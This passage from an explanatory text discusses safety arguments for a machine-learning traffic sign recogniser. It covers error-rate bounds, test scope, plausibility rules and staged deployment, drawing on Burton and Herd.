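| The data are sufficient | Counts of images for each condition, and checks of the labels |
| The design can meet the requirements | Comparisons of network types, plausibility checks and scope detectors |
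| The trained model meets the requirements | 70 errors in 9,300 accepted images, plus stress tests |
| Engineers will deal with weaknesses that appear in use | Monitoring, error reports from cars and a procedure for updates |

The test result supports mainly the fourth claim, and only if the first two are true. Burton and Herd make this dependence explicit by separating the measured failure rate from the rate in operation. The two can differ because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs on real roads. Statistical confidence accounts only for random variation in which test images were drawn. It takes judgement to decide whether the developers drew them from the right conditions or overlooked a condition.

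For each important step, engineers can ask whether its assumptions are valid, whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether the conclusion follows. For example, Burton and Herd point out that using a detector for unfamiliar images assumes that such images occur and cause dangerous errors. The evidence comes from experiments, which may use the wrong kind of unfamiliar image. The conclusion may not follow either, because if unfamiliar images cause only 5% of the dangerous misreadings, even a perfect detector leaves the other 95%.

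Some researchers calculate a single number for the confidence in a whole argument. Burton and Herd warn that such calculations need reliable confidence values for each step, and that these values are partly subjective.

### Narrowing what is left open

Data requirements can reduce the number of conditions in which the model's behavior is unknown, but covering every combination of conditions quickly takes too many images. With 43 signs, five kinds of weather, and day and night, there are 430 combinations. To support the claim that the error rate is below 1% in each, developers would need about 300 error-free images per combination, or 129,000 in total, which is about ten times the size of the German benchmark's test set. Developers therefore have to concentrate on the combinations where errors are likely or dangerous, such as stop signs at night in rain.

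Testers can collect a larger share of images from conditions such as rain than would occur in normal driving, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the average error rate. For example, 3,000 rainy images would give a fairly precise error rate for rain, which would then count for only 6% of the overall figure if it rains 6% of the time.

Partial written rules can also lower the error rate. A sign can't change from 30 to 80 between two video frames, and a 120 km/h limit is implausible in a residential street. Suppose rules like these, fixed before the test, reject 20 of the 70 misreadings and 10 correct outputs. The system then accepts 9,270 images with 50 errors, and the upper bound falls from 0.92% to 0.68%. The rules also apply in snow, which the test data don't contain, but nobody has measured how many errors they catch there.

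Engineers can prove that the model obeys some rules. Burton and Herd mention methods that check every possible small change to a given image and show that none alters the output. Such proofs currently work only for limited problems, and they cover only the images that engineers choose and small changes to those images.

Changing the task can help more than adding rules. Burton and Herd discuss a model that must recognise pedestrians, whose appearance nobody can describe completely. They suggest requiring it to detect all obstacles instead, so that the car doesn't depend on how the model distinguishes a person in a costume from a statue. Similarly, a sign recogniser that only has to report the speed limit could treat two designs of the same sign as one class.

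### Whether the number gives false assurance

The requirement "at most 1%, at 95% confidence" arguably sounds far more certain than it is. Suppose the scope is specified only as "German roads" and the test contains no snow. If 1% of the images in use show snow and the recogniser accepts them all but misreads 40%, the overall error rate is about 1.1%. This violates the requirement even though the calculation was correct. A larger test from the same source would only make the bound look more precise.

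Developers can also abuse a vague scope. In the rain example, suppose 700 of the 10,000 test images were rainy, and the developers declared rain out of scope after seeing the results. The system would then have accepted 8,700 of 9,300 images, or 93.5%, with an error bound of about 0.83%. It would pass comfortably without any improvement to the recogniser, and drivers would not benefit if the car still used it in rain.

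*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* notes that the usual definitions of "risk" cover already identified events whose occurrence or consequences are uncertain. These definitions leave out events that nobody foresaw, and a test designed around known events will usually leave them out too.

Defenders of numerical requirements can reply that dropping the number would only hide the part of this ignorance that developers can measure, including the 12 errors in rain, without removing any of it. A number with a precise scope is also easier to refute than a claim like "The recogniser is robust", which gives a critic nothing comparable to check. If the scope lists daylight, night, dry weather and rain, anyone can see that snow is missing, and the car can switch off the recogniser when it snows.

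The reply is convincing when the developers fixed the scope before the test and defined it by conditions that the car can measure. It fails when nobody can list the conditions that matter, a limit that Burton and Herd accept. They think a convincing argument may be possible if either the task and surroundings or the model's behaviour is well understood, but inconceivable with current methods if both are highly uncertain.

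In such cases, they advise restricting the use of the system and relaxing the restrictions as evidence comes in. A carmaker could first allow the recogniser to control speed only on motorways in dry weather. Elsewhere, it would read signs without affecting the car. People could then check a random sample of those readings, and the carmaker could add rain to the scope once enough of the readings made in rain were found to be correct.
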